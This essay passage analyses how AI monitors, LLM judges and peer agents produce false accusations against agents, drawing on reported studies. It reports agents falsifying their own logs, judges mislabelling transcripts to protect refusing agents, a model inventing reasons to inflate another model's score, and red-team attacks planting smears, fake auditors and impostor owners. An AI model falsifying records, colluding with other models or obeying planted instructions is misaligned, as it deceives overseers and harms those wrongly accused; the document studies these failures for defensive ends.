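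The wrong training can make an accuser more prone to false accusations. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewarding an auditor for investigations that turned up concerning behaviour and for finding behaviours they had planted in its targets. It learned to "manufacture alarming findings" or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead, but had to include innocent targets in the training to keep false positives low. In their best version, innocent targets made up half of the training.

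These tests include too few innocent cases to show that a monitor has reached the 0.1% false-alarm rate that the worked example requires. Gemini's single false alarm in 35 honest failures is a rate of 3%, but Kezendirane's 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 15%. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor makes no false alarms in n innocent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n. To show a rate below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 innocent cases without a false alarm. Even with no false alarms, METR's 1,014 confirmed innocent runs could only show a rate below about 0.3%.

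Very small tests provide almost no evidence about how often auditors make false accusations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an auditing agent examine models together. The pair identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two innocent models. This result is encouraging about detection, but a method that wrongly flags half of all innocent models would still clear both of them one time in four.

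### Errors that add up over many actions

The lowest false positive rate in this research comes from a system that judges single actions. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which model-based classifiers approve or block the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full system also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

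If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, an innocent agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. A platform that counted every block against the agent would soon have a mark against most of its innocent agents. Claude Code doesn't count blocks this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a blocked agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Anthropic also reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Manual review is a fair baseline for a tool that replaces it, but users who click through prompts set a low standard for judging accusations.

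Error rates can also change sharply with the situation. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of the same system on 128 scenarios that varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do. Of 253 actions, the system rightly blocked 27, wrongly blocked 22, and let through 115 that it should have blocked. Its precision was 55%, compared with 16% in the worked example, but precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. In this test, 56% of the actions were violations, so a blocked action was no more likely to be a violation than one picked at random.

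All of these figures are for monitors, and none shows how often a peer's report is wrong. A monitor's owner knows which logs the monitor read, but a peer reports one agent and leaves no list of the agents it saw and decided not to report. Unless the platform can reconstruct what the peer read, it can calculate the precision of the peer's past reports but not the peer's false positive rate.

### Errors in moderating people

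Platforms have made automated accusations against human users for much longer. YouTube's Content ID system compares videos with files that rights holders supply and makes a copyright claim when it finds a match. It made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's first copyright transparency report. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes.

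Uploaders successfully disputed only 0.3% of Content ID claims and won most of the disputes they filed, but neither figure is the share of claims that were wrong. Some uploaders don't dispute a claim because they know it is right, while others don't understand the process or are afraid of losing their channel. Uploaders can also win a dispute over a correct claim if the claimant doesn't respond in time.

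The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. By the European Commission's count, users complained to platforms about roughly 165 million moderation decisions over about two years, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. The independent bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported that year that more than three-quarters of its decisions had gone against the platform, but this included cases the platform lost by default because it never supplied the disputed content.

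In January 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate covers all removals, not only those that users appealed, so it implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Kaplan also wrote that Meta was removing millions of items a day, less than 1% of what people posted. Wrong removals were therefore less than about 0.2% of all posts. That is close to the rate that the worked example requires for 90% precision, but it still meant hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. Meta gave these numbers while announcing that it would moderate less, so it had some reason to stress its errors.

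### Why appeals do not reveal the false positive rate

An invented example shows how far apart the figures can be. People publish 100,000 posts on a platform, and 1,000 break a rule. The platform removes 900 of those and, by mistake, 100 innocent posts. Thirty of the 100 wronged users appeal, as do 20 of the 900 who broke the rule. The platform decides every appeal correctly and restores 30 posts.

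The reversal rate is 30 of 50, or 60%. The share of removals that were wrong is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is 100 of the 99,000 innocent posts, or about 0.1%. A newspaper could report any of these as the platform's error rate.

The reversal rate depends mostly on who appeals. If the platform adds a one-click appeal button and 450 of the guilty users appeal, the rate drops from 60% to about 6%, even though the platform removes the same posts. If appealing becomes so tedious that only people with a very strong case do it, the rate rises. This may partly explain why the independent bodies in Europe overturn a larger share of decisions than the platforms do, since users who take a dispute that far are probably more confident than most.

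To find out how often an automated accuser is wrong, a platform has to check cases that nobody appealed. It can review a random sample of flagged cases to estimate what share of the flags are correct, and a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many violations the accuser misses. The reviewers shouldn't know which sample a case came from, because they are more likely to agree with a flag if they know about it.

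### What carries over to agents

The arithmetic is the same for agents, but appeals are an even worse guide to how many accusations are wrong. An agent's decision to appeal may depend on one line in its instructions, while a person's depends on knowledge, patience and anger. If the haulier's agent automatically contests every flag and another carrier's agent contests none, their reversal rates will reflect those settings and not how often the platform accused each of them wrongly.

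Agents leave fuller records than people do, which gives them a large advantage. A moderator who reads a sarcastic post has to guess what the writer meant, but Kezendirane could replay every action an agent took and test whether the score would have changed without the suspicious ones. On a real platform, an investigator who could do this would clear many innocent agents that a model judge had flagged.

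Full records are useful only if someone can read and trust them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face, drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on computing and had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record, for example by making it look like they had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale, but it weakens the assumption that a log is neutral evidence.

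Agents are so numerous and act so quickly that even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations. If a million innocent agents each take 200 actions in a day, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action results in 800,000 false flags, far more than people can review before the sanctions take effect. Automated monitors' errors also come in batches. Human moderators have off days and disagree with each other, so their mistakes are scattered over many users. But if a monitor misreads a new backup program as data theft, it will flag every agent that runs the program, perhaps within the same minute. Those flags all come from one mistake, so a platform that counts each as separate evidence will become more confident in a false accusation.

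## Bias in language models that act as judges

A platform that receives more flags than people can review will probably let a language model decide some of the cases. Like any monitor, the model makes mistakes, and some of them come from bias, which means that something other than the evidence consistently shifts its verdicts in one direction. Bias is worse for an accused agent than random error because a second hearing before the same model will probably repeat the mistake.

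Most researchers who study these biases have models grade answers rather than decide guilt. Their results show what can sway a judge, but the effect on an accused agent usually has to be inferred. A few newer experiments have models judge the conduct of agents, and these deserve more weight.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge reads one long text and returns a verdict. The text contains a prompt that sets the task, a rubric that lists the criteria, and a transcript of the agent's actions. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) reproduces a complete example. Its prompt includes the user's request, background material with a note on how far to trust it, and the full record of what the agent did. Under the rubric, the judge assesses whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorised, and whether it did anything unsafe even if the user wanted it. The judge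 has to identify the strongest evidence of risk and the strongest counterevidence before giving a score. It also has instructions not to flag harmless actions "merely because harm is conceivable".

Some judges give a score, which the owner turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. Others compare two texts and pick one. Researchers mostly use comparisons to rank chatbots' answers, but a platform could also use them when the reporter and the accused agent give conflicting accounts.

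### Order of presentation

To measure the effect of order, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge should pick the first position half the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges this way and measured how far each one's rate was from half. The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Leaving ties aside, a judge with a bias of 0.192 picks one position about 69% of the time.

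If the freight platform always shows its judge the importer's report first and the haulier's reply second, a judge that favours the first position would side with the accuser in many close cases. This study did not test disputes between agents, but the platform would have no reason to expect the bias to disappear in them.

Running the judge again in the same order won't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the more biased judges, yet both gave almost the same verdicts each time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) similarly found that a judge of agents' work agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed, but the judge's consistency is not evidence that it was right.

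The remedy is to run the judge in both orders and treat the case as undecided if the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. This takes one extra run, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Length and fluency

In 2023, model judges had a reputation for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). However, they used a single rubric and ordinary pairs of answers, so the result doesn't show that a judge would ignore deliberate padding.

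*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this more directly by including answers that had been padded with filler or cut short. Most of the five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually preferred the complete version when the shorter one left something out. A long reply to an accusation might therefore help the haulier with one judge and hurt it with another.

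Fluency is harder to isolate. An innocent agent that runs on a small, cheap model may defend itself clumsily, and these studies don't show how much that would hurt its case. One possible remedy is to have a separate model rewrite both sides' statements in a uniform style. Chae, Kim and colleagues did this with research proposals before judges scored them in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). The rewriting model could change a statement's meaning, so the judge should still check important claims against the platform's log.

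### A judge that has heard the accusation

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a judge that has been told of an accusation. The judges had to decide whether an agent had completed a task, and they had tools to check the agent's files and databases. Each judge first gave a verdict without any hint. The researchers then added a false note that contradicted the verdict. One version claimed that "a domain expert" had reviewed the work and confidently found some requirements unmet.

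The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. It affected all four judges on all five sets of tasks. In one case, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed all 200 were there but still failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

When the two Claude judges made a harmful reversal, they had usually reached the right conclusion and then overridden it (67% of cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7). The other two judges more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence. Giving a judge access to the facts is therefore not enough to protect an accused agent.

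False notes also did more damage when they condemned good work than when they praised bad work, on four of the five sets of tasks. A confident false accusation is therefore likely to hurt an innocent agent more than a confident false defense would help a guilty one.

Failing a task is not misconduct, and a peer's report carries less authority than an expert's review. But when Brown and colleagues varied the supposed source, every source that asserted a fault had a substantial effect, including an earlier model judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. (Judges also respond to pressure from several accusers at once, which the next section covers.)

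The note also influenced the judge far more when it asserted that a fault was present than when it asked the judge to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". The freight platform should therefore ask the judge whether the haulier's agent had permission to copy the 4,000 addresses, rather than forward the importer's claim that the agent "is stealing customer data".

Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. Without any remedy, a false note reversed 18% of its correct verdicts. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced this to 5%, while making the judge cite evidence for each requirement reduced it only to 16%. But with the instruction, notes favoring the correct verdict corrected only 12% of the judge's wrong verdicts, down from 30%. The researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against, so the 5% figure is probably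 optimistic.

A platform could instead have the judge rule on the log before it sees the report, as in the experiment's first step. If the report then changes the verdict, the judge should have to cite evidence it had missed. This would keep some of the useful corrections without letting the accuser's confidence count as evidence.

### The framing of the question

A judge may also answer the same question differently when it is reworded. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes a way to measure this by asking a question in both positive and negative forms. If a judge answers yes to both "Did the agent break the rule?" and "Did the agent follow the rule?", the wording determined at least one of the answers. *FramingQA* (2026) found such inconsistencies in law, medicine, finance and robotics when a question named either the correct answer or a wrong one.

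Criminal cases give a better idea of how framing affects guilty verdicts. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that court documents usually describe the facts from the prosecution's side. They collected 3,412 South Korean cases that ended in acquittal. A model that other researchers had trained to predict verdicts found 82.93% of the defendants guilty. Jeong and Lee's system, in which a second copy of the model argues for the defence at each stage, found 16.69% guilty.

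This comparison overstates the benefit of the defence lawyer, because the first model had learned about innocence from artificially rewritten cases and performed badly on real ones. A smaller test changed only whether the lawyer was present. Adding the lawyer reduced wrongful convictions from 53% of innocent defendants to 11%, but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% of guilty defendants to 34%. The lawyer mostly replaced wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals, but it also made the system somewhat more accurate. Among 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants, the total number of wrong verdicts would fall from about 57 to 45.

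The structure of the questions had a large effect on the verdicts even without a lawyer. When the model first had to list the elements of the crime, it convicted 56% of the innocent defendants. When it had to work through three legal stages, it convicted 18% of the innocent but acquitted 78% of the guilty.

All of these models were small, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead. But an agent's accuser writes the first account of the facts, as a prosecutor does. A platform that uses a model judge should at least ask for the accused agent's side, and could assign another agent to argue it. It should also measure how often the defence gets guilty agents acquitted, because a lower conviction rate could mean only that the judge has become more lenient.

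### A judge of its own model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of its model family. It can be measured by comparing how a judge rates its own answer with how other judges rate that answer. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is a poorer measure, because that answer may really be the best.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *SecRespond* (2026) found little self-preference in three judges that graded agents' responses to security breaches, and *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign of it in grades for child safety.

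Chae and colleagues offer a possible explanation for self-preference, the tendency of judges to favour their own output. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Self-preference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. When they then labelled some of the selections, judges scored those labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them.

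A platform should therefore hide which model an agent runs on, because the label alone can change a score. But the medical study suggests that hiding the label isn't enough if the judge can still respond to a familiar style. The detailed rubric in *SecRespond* may have reduced the effect of such preferences on its judges' scores, though *SecRespond* didn't test this.

None of these experiments had a judge rule on its own misconduct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having models rate the risk or correctness of an action, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just taken it. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve unsafe code in the conversation where it had written the code than in a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation,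 but at 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Chae's judges were scoring stories, which have no right answer, so a label could influence them more. This may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Khullar's result also suggests that a new copy of a model, reading the log as an outsider, is a safer judge than the agent that did the work, though it may still not be impartial. If the importer's agent runs on the same model as the judge and the haulier's doesn't, even slight leniency towards the importer's account would count against the haulier.

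### A judge that knows what its verdict will do

A judge may also change its verdict because of the consequences. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, using 18 transcripts in which an agent refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The judge only had to say whether the agent had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

In one version, the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview then wrongly labelled 85.6% of the transcripts "compliant". When the warning applied to the "compliant" label instead, the figure fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequences must have caused the difference.

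Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of cases under the first warning. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, such as AI welfare and mass surveillance, so these results don't show that the other models are impartial. Those models might skew their verdicts on other subjects.

Here the bias protected agents that had broken an instruction. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro similarly invented technical reasons to mark another model's wrong answers as correct, which raised that model's score. It isn't clear whether judges would also convict innocent agents whose conduct they disliked. Either way, a platform has little reason to tell a judge that a guilty verdict will lead to removal, since the penalty isn't evidence of what the agent did.

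Lynch and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, which specified that an agent's refusal counts as non-compliance even if the agent has ethical reasons. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases. When Claude judges gave no valid label, most of their responses were deliberate refusals to judge. Such a refusal is much better than a false verdict because the platform can detect it and send the case to someone else. In a separate test with the original rubric, the researchers gave judges an explicit option to decline. Most Claude judges used it often, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases.

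### Why a second judge helps less than it seems

Adding a second judge and convicting only when both agree can reduce false convictions, but judges that learned from similar data and read the same log tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge wrongly convicts 5% of innocent agents and their errors are independent, both will wrongly convict only 0.25% of them. Shared mistakes raise that rate.

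Let p be each judge's false positive rate and r the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always err together. The chance that both convict an innocent agent is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each have an error rate p of 5%, and their errors have a correlation r of 0.5, both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases (0.25% plus 2.375%). That is about ten times the rate for independent judges and about half the error rate of a single judge.

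Correlated errors have just as large an effect on precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, adding a second monitor with unrelated errors raised precision from 16% to just under 80%. If the two monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, precision would rise only to about 26%, because the second monitor would confirm about 260 of the 495 false flags instead of 25.

Measured correlations between judges' errors are not far below 0.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. It was 0.44 when the judges chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

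The next table applies these correlations to two judges that each wrongly convict 5% of innocent agents.

| Correlation between errors | Source of the correlation | Innocent agents both judges convict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent judges | 0.25% |
| 0.34 | SynthAVE, different families | 1.9% |
| 0.39 | Kohli, average of all pairs | 2.1% |
| 0.53 | SynthAVE, same family | 2.8% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 5% |

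These are estimates, since neither study measured errors about innocent agents, and the correlation there could be higher or lower.

Larger panels have the same problem. A standard formula converts n judges with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of Kohli's questions were ambiguous, but the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

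The usual remedy for correlated errors is to mix model families, but the evidence for it is uneven. Mixing clearly reduced the correlation in *SynthAVE*, where the panel also outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between other judges, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

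A mixed panel still helps limit the influence of one model's self-preference and identify cases that need human review. When Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when they were unanimous. But a platform shouldn't treat unanimity as independent confirmation, especially if every judge has read the same accusation, since the false expert's note swayed all four of Brown's judges. Withholding the accusation from at least one judge would probably increase independence more than adding another judge that has read it.

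### Checking the judge against people

The remedies so far target particular biases. To find out whether a judge is good enough overall, a platform has to compare its verdicts with careful human decisions on similar cases. The results of such comparisons vary widely. In *SecRespond*, a security expert graded a sample of the agents' work without seeing the judges' scores, and 98% of the judges' scores were within one point of the expert's. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with people about safety in 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%).

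A judge that usually agrees with human labels can still make errors that are nearly all false accusations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, as a judge of agents that could remember earlier tasks. The judge agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time. But it flagged 112 of the 678 responses that people considered safe, a false positive rate of 16.5%, and missed only 2 of the 177 unsafe ones. A platform that looked only at overall agreement would not know that 112 of the judge's 114 errors were false accusations.

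Some agreement also happens by chance, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% raw agreement on one popular benchmark had a kappa of around 0.48. They also found that a judge's rank could change by as many as 15 places between benchmarks, so a good result on chatbot answers is weak evidence of how well a judge will assess agents accused of theft.

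*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with three human annotators on 200 examples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people about whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have or damaged its environment, but they struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action through a long log. The haulier's case is of this harder kind, since a judge can easily see the copying in the log but not whether it was permitted.

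A platform should therefore calibrate a judge separately for each kind of accusation, and include enough innocent agents to measure its false positive rate. If the judge convicts too many innocent agents of one kind of offense, the platform can raise the threshold for that accusation or send those cases to people. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that owners should also use a judge's measured error rates to correct the totals they report, much as the owner of the example monitor could estimate the base rate from its flags.

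## How honest agents are led to accuse an innocent one

When several agents make the same accusation, a safety desk has good reason to take it more seriously, provided that each agent saw the misconduct for itself. But agents often repeat what other agents told them, so dozens can sincerely accuse an innocent agent even though none of them saw it do anything wrong.

### Independent and copied reports

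Suppose 1% of the agents on the freight platform steal data, and a peer is five times as likely to report a guilty agent as an innocent one. Before any report, the odds that the haulier's agent is guilty are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies those odds by five. One report makes them 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%, and three reports make them 125 to 99, or about 56%.

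If the second and third reporters only repeated the first one's message, the odds stay at 5 to 99. Both would have repeated it whether or not the haulier was guilty, so their reports add no evidence.

Many reports are only partly independent. For example, two agents that read the log separately may both mistake the nightly backup for theft. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models such cases with a source that has one reading of the facts and sends several reports, each of which may garble that reading. The next table applies this model to the freight platform and shows the probability of guilt after three accusations. It assumes that each reporter accuses five-sixths of the guilty agents it examines and one-sixth of the innocent ones, which gives the factor of five.

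| Correlation between the reporters' errors | Probability that the target is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent reports) | 56% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 7% |
| 1 (copies) | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between reporters' mistakes removes most of the value of the second and third reports. Guilty agents are so rare that when three reporters who tend to make the same mistakes all accuse the same agent, they are usually wrong.

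The safety desk can't tell which row of the table applies by reading the reports more carefully. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two agreeing reports, each right 70% of the time, about a claim that was 50% likely beforehand. The claim is now 70% likely if one report copies the other, and about 84% likely if they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the reports must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one of them.

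Looking for similar wording doesn't solve the problem. Bara had a small model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, then used a program to group the reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while raising the number of memos behind the reports from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara wrote the explanations from templates to make the test hard, so the result doesn't show how often such a program would fail in practice. It does show that the program can mistake three rewordings of one rumour for independent reports, or treat three independent reports as one because they use the same phrases.

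Bara also measured how much confidence the copies create. A method that treated all reports as independent gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. They did so 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo, because the ranges had become far too narrow. The method worked well again when each of 16 reports came from a different memo, so the number of reports was not in itself the problem.

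### How models weigh repetition

Model judges often count copies as extra evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), judges read false reports about invented people and could answer "true", "unsure" or "false". Gemini Pro called the claim true 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and 100% after three differently worded versions. The 100% figure is the most worrying for an accused agent, because agents usually reword a rumour when they pass it on.

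Some models judge better when told that the reports share a source. When a note explained that all the copies were reprints of one story, Gemini Flash accepted the claim less often, but the smaller models phi4 and Llama 3.2 did not change significantly.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found larger effects in some stronger models. They compared two speakers who relied on the same observation with two who each had their own. The difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. But GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to a similar difference in another part of the test (0.7 points), so a platform can't assume that a model will always take into account whether reports share a source. The researchers also told the models where each report came from, which a judge on the freight platform would first have to find out.

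### False conclusions from true facts

Agents can also reach the same false accusation without copying each other, if they all read the same misleading evidence. Hu, He and colleagues gave agents posts about six news events (*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, 2026). Every post was true, but the researchers had arranged them to suggest a rumour that no post established. In one example, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported the officer's death, and the agent concluded that the officer was the first victim.

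Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents took a majority vote and when a judge reviewed the agents' reasoning along with the posts, because the voters and the judge relied on the same posts.

Five honest agents could each read the log entry for the haulier's backup, wrongly infer theft and send a report. All five reports would rest on that one entry.

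Hu and colleagues tested a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, and tells the agent if none does. The monitor made agents' decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate. In the haulier's case, the verifier should look for an entry showing that the copying was unauthorised, but would find none.

### One planted claim and 42 accusers

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and could post on a forum, send private messages and trade goods. The agents had already been interacting with each other for weeks.

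The researchers got one agent to post a made-up warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. More agents then joined in, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some invented supporting details, such as that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

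The invented details are more dangerous than the number of comments, because an agent that describes a new incident looks like another witness, not like one that is only repeating a rumour. If a verifier mistook just five of the 42 agents for independent witnesses, and assumed that each report multiplied the odds of guilt by five, as in the freight example, it would put the probability of guilt at 97%. The correct figure would still be 1%, because nobody had seen anything and the researchers would have planted the claim whether or not the target was guilty.

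The agent that posted the warning also wrote 108 of the comments, while the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. This fits a finding in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studied debates among agents that did not mean to deceive. Misinformed agents' answers spread because those agents disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last, not because they were more persuasive than the others. A persistent agent could have a similar advantage on a forum, although forums differ from debates.

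On Microsoft's platform, agents' votes determined each agent's reputation score, and low scores restricted access to certain tools. A smear could therefore penalize its target even though nobody had filed a report or examined any evidence. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether the target lost any tools. The dissenter also risked losing tools, since defending the accused could lose it votes. That risk gives other agents a reason to stay silent, which makes the accusation appear to have more support than it does.

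An investigator who traced the smear to the first post would find an agent whose owner had neither written nor approved the post. Nothing in the agent's activity pointed to the researchers. Punishing that agent would leave whoever planted the claim free to use another agent.

The researchers nudged some of the supporters, so it's hard to know how far the claim would have spread otherwise. They also don't report a comparison with a true warning. If a true warning would have drawn as many comments, a verifier can't use the number of comments to judge whether a warning is true.

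### False corroborators and the agents that resisted

Agents that try to check a claim can still be fooled if they ask accomplices of whoever made it. In another Microsoft test, the researchers controlled three agents with official-sounding names, which contacted other agents about a fake audit and vouched for each other. Many agents accepted this as verification. One gave the supposed auditors summaries of its private conversations with five other agents, and another let them add text to its permanent instructions. Three Sybil identities could support a false accusation in the same way, though this test involved private data rather than accusations.

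Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". Microsoft Research doesn't report how many refused.

Resistance also spread between agents. One agent's privacy manifesto became a top post, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The manifesto spread much as the smear did, because agents adopted what they read on the forum. But it accused nobody, and an agent that follows it too strictly only withholds some data unnecessarily. A platform can therefore let general warnings spread freely while requiring evidence for any warning that names an agent.

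*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. In its study, two agents always refused to cooperate, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still did better than the two colluders, because capable agents compared the reports and discounted the false ones. However, the colluders exposed themselves by repeatedly cheating the agents they dealt with. An agent reading a forum post about a stranger has no such experience to check the post against.

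### A planted list and an impostor

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory trial described earlier, reports two cases in which an agent acted on false accusations against people.

In case 10, an agent managed a chat server under written rules that someone other than its owner could edit. That person added a list of banned members and their alleged offences, such as violence and privacy violations, and asked the agent to enforce it. The agent removed members, including researchers. It refused the planted instructions about half the time, but the person reworded them until it complied.

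The list gave a reason for each ban but no evidence. The agent may have taken the list as the result of an investigation and seen nothing left to check. Other instructions in the same document led it to try to get other agents to shut down, so it would probably have treated an accused agent no better than it treated the researchers.

In case 11, a researcher posed as the agent's owner and claimed that a named person was planning to harm others. The agent emailed the claim to its entire mailing list and to others. It also tried to post about it on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented this. Several recipients soon wrote to the researcher to ask about the message. They were right to ask because, although they knew the agent, its only source was an impostor.

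Case 16 shows that agents can also warn each other correctly. A researcher testing the agents asked two of them separately to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When the two later talked, the agent that had refused warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us" and listed the requests it had received. The other agent recognised them, asked the owner for guidance, and said it would refuse such requests in future.

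This warning was much better evidence than the smear on Microsoft's platform because it described specific requests that the second agent could check against its own experience. Still, the second agent quickly accepted the first one's interpretation. The researchers also could not find the new policy in the second agent's stored memory, so it might have complied again the next time.

Shapira and colleagues say these case studies were meant to establish that the weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They also disregarded the software's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to the agents. The refusals "roughly half the time" in case 10 therefore don't show how often agents resist planted accusations elsewhere.

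### What would have broken each chain

Authenticated identity, meaning proof that only the agent's real owner could provide, would have stopped the impostor in case 11. The proof has to come through a channel that the impostor doesn't control. In another case from the same trial, two agents received an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's accounts. They messaged one of those accounts to ask whether it was genuine, and took the reply as proof. They were right to reject the email, but a thief who controlled the account would have given the same reply.

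Authentication could also have exposed the three false auditors, but only if it revealed that one party controlled them all. Checking each account separately would have shown only that all three were valid. Authentication would not have helped against the smear, because the warning did come from the account that posted it.

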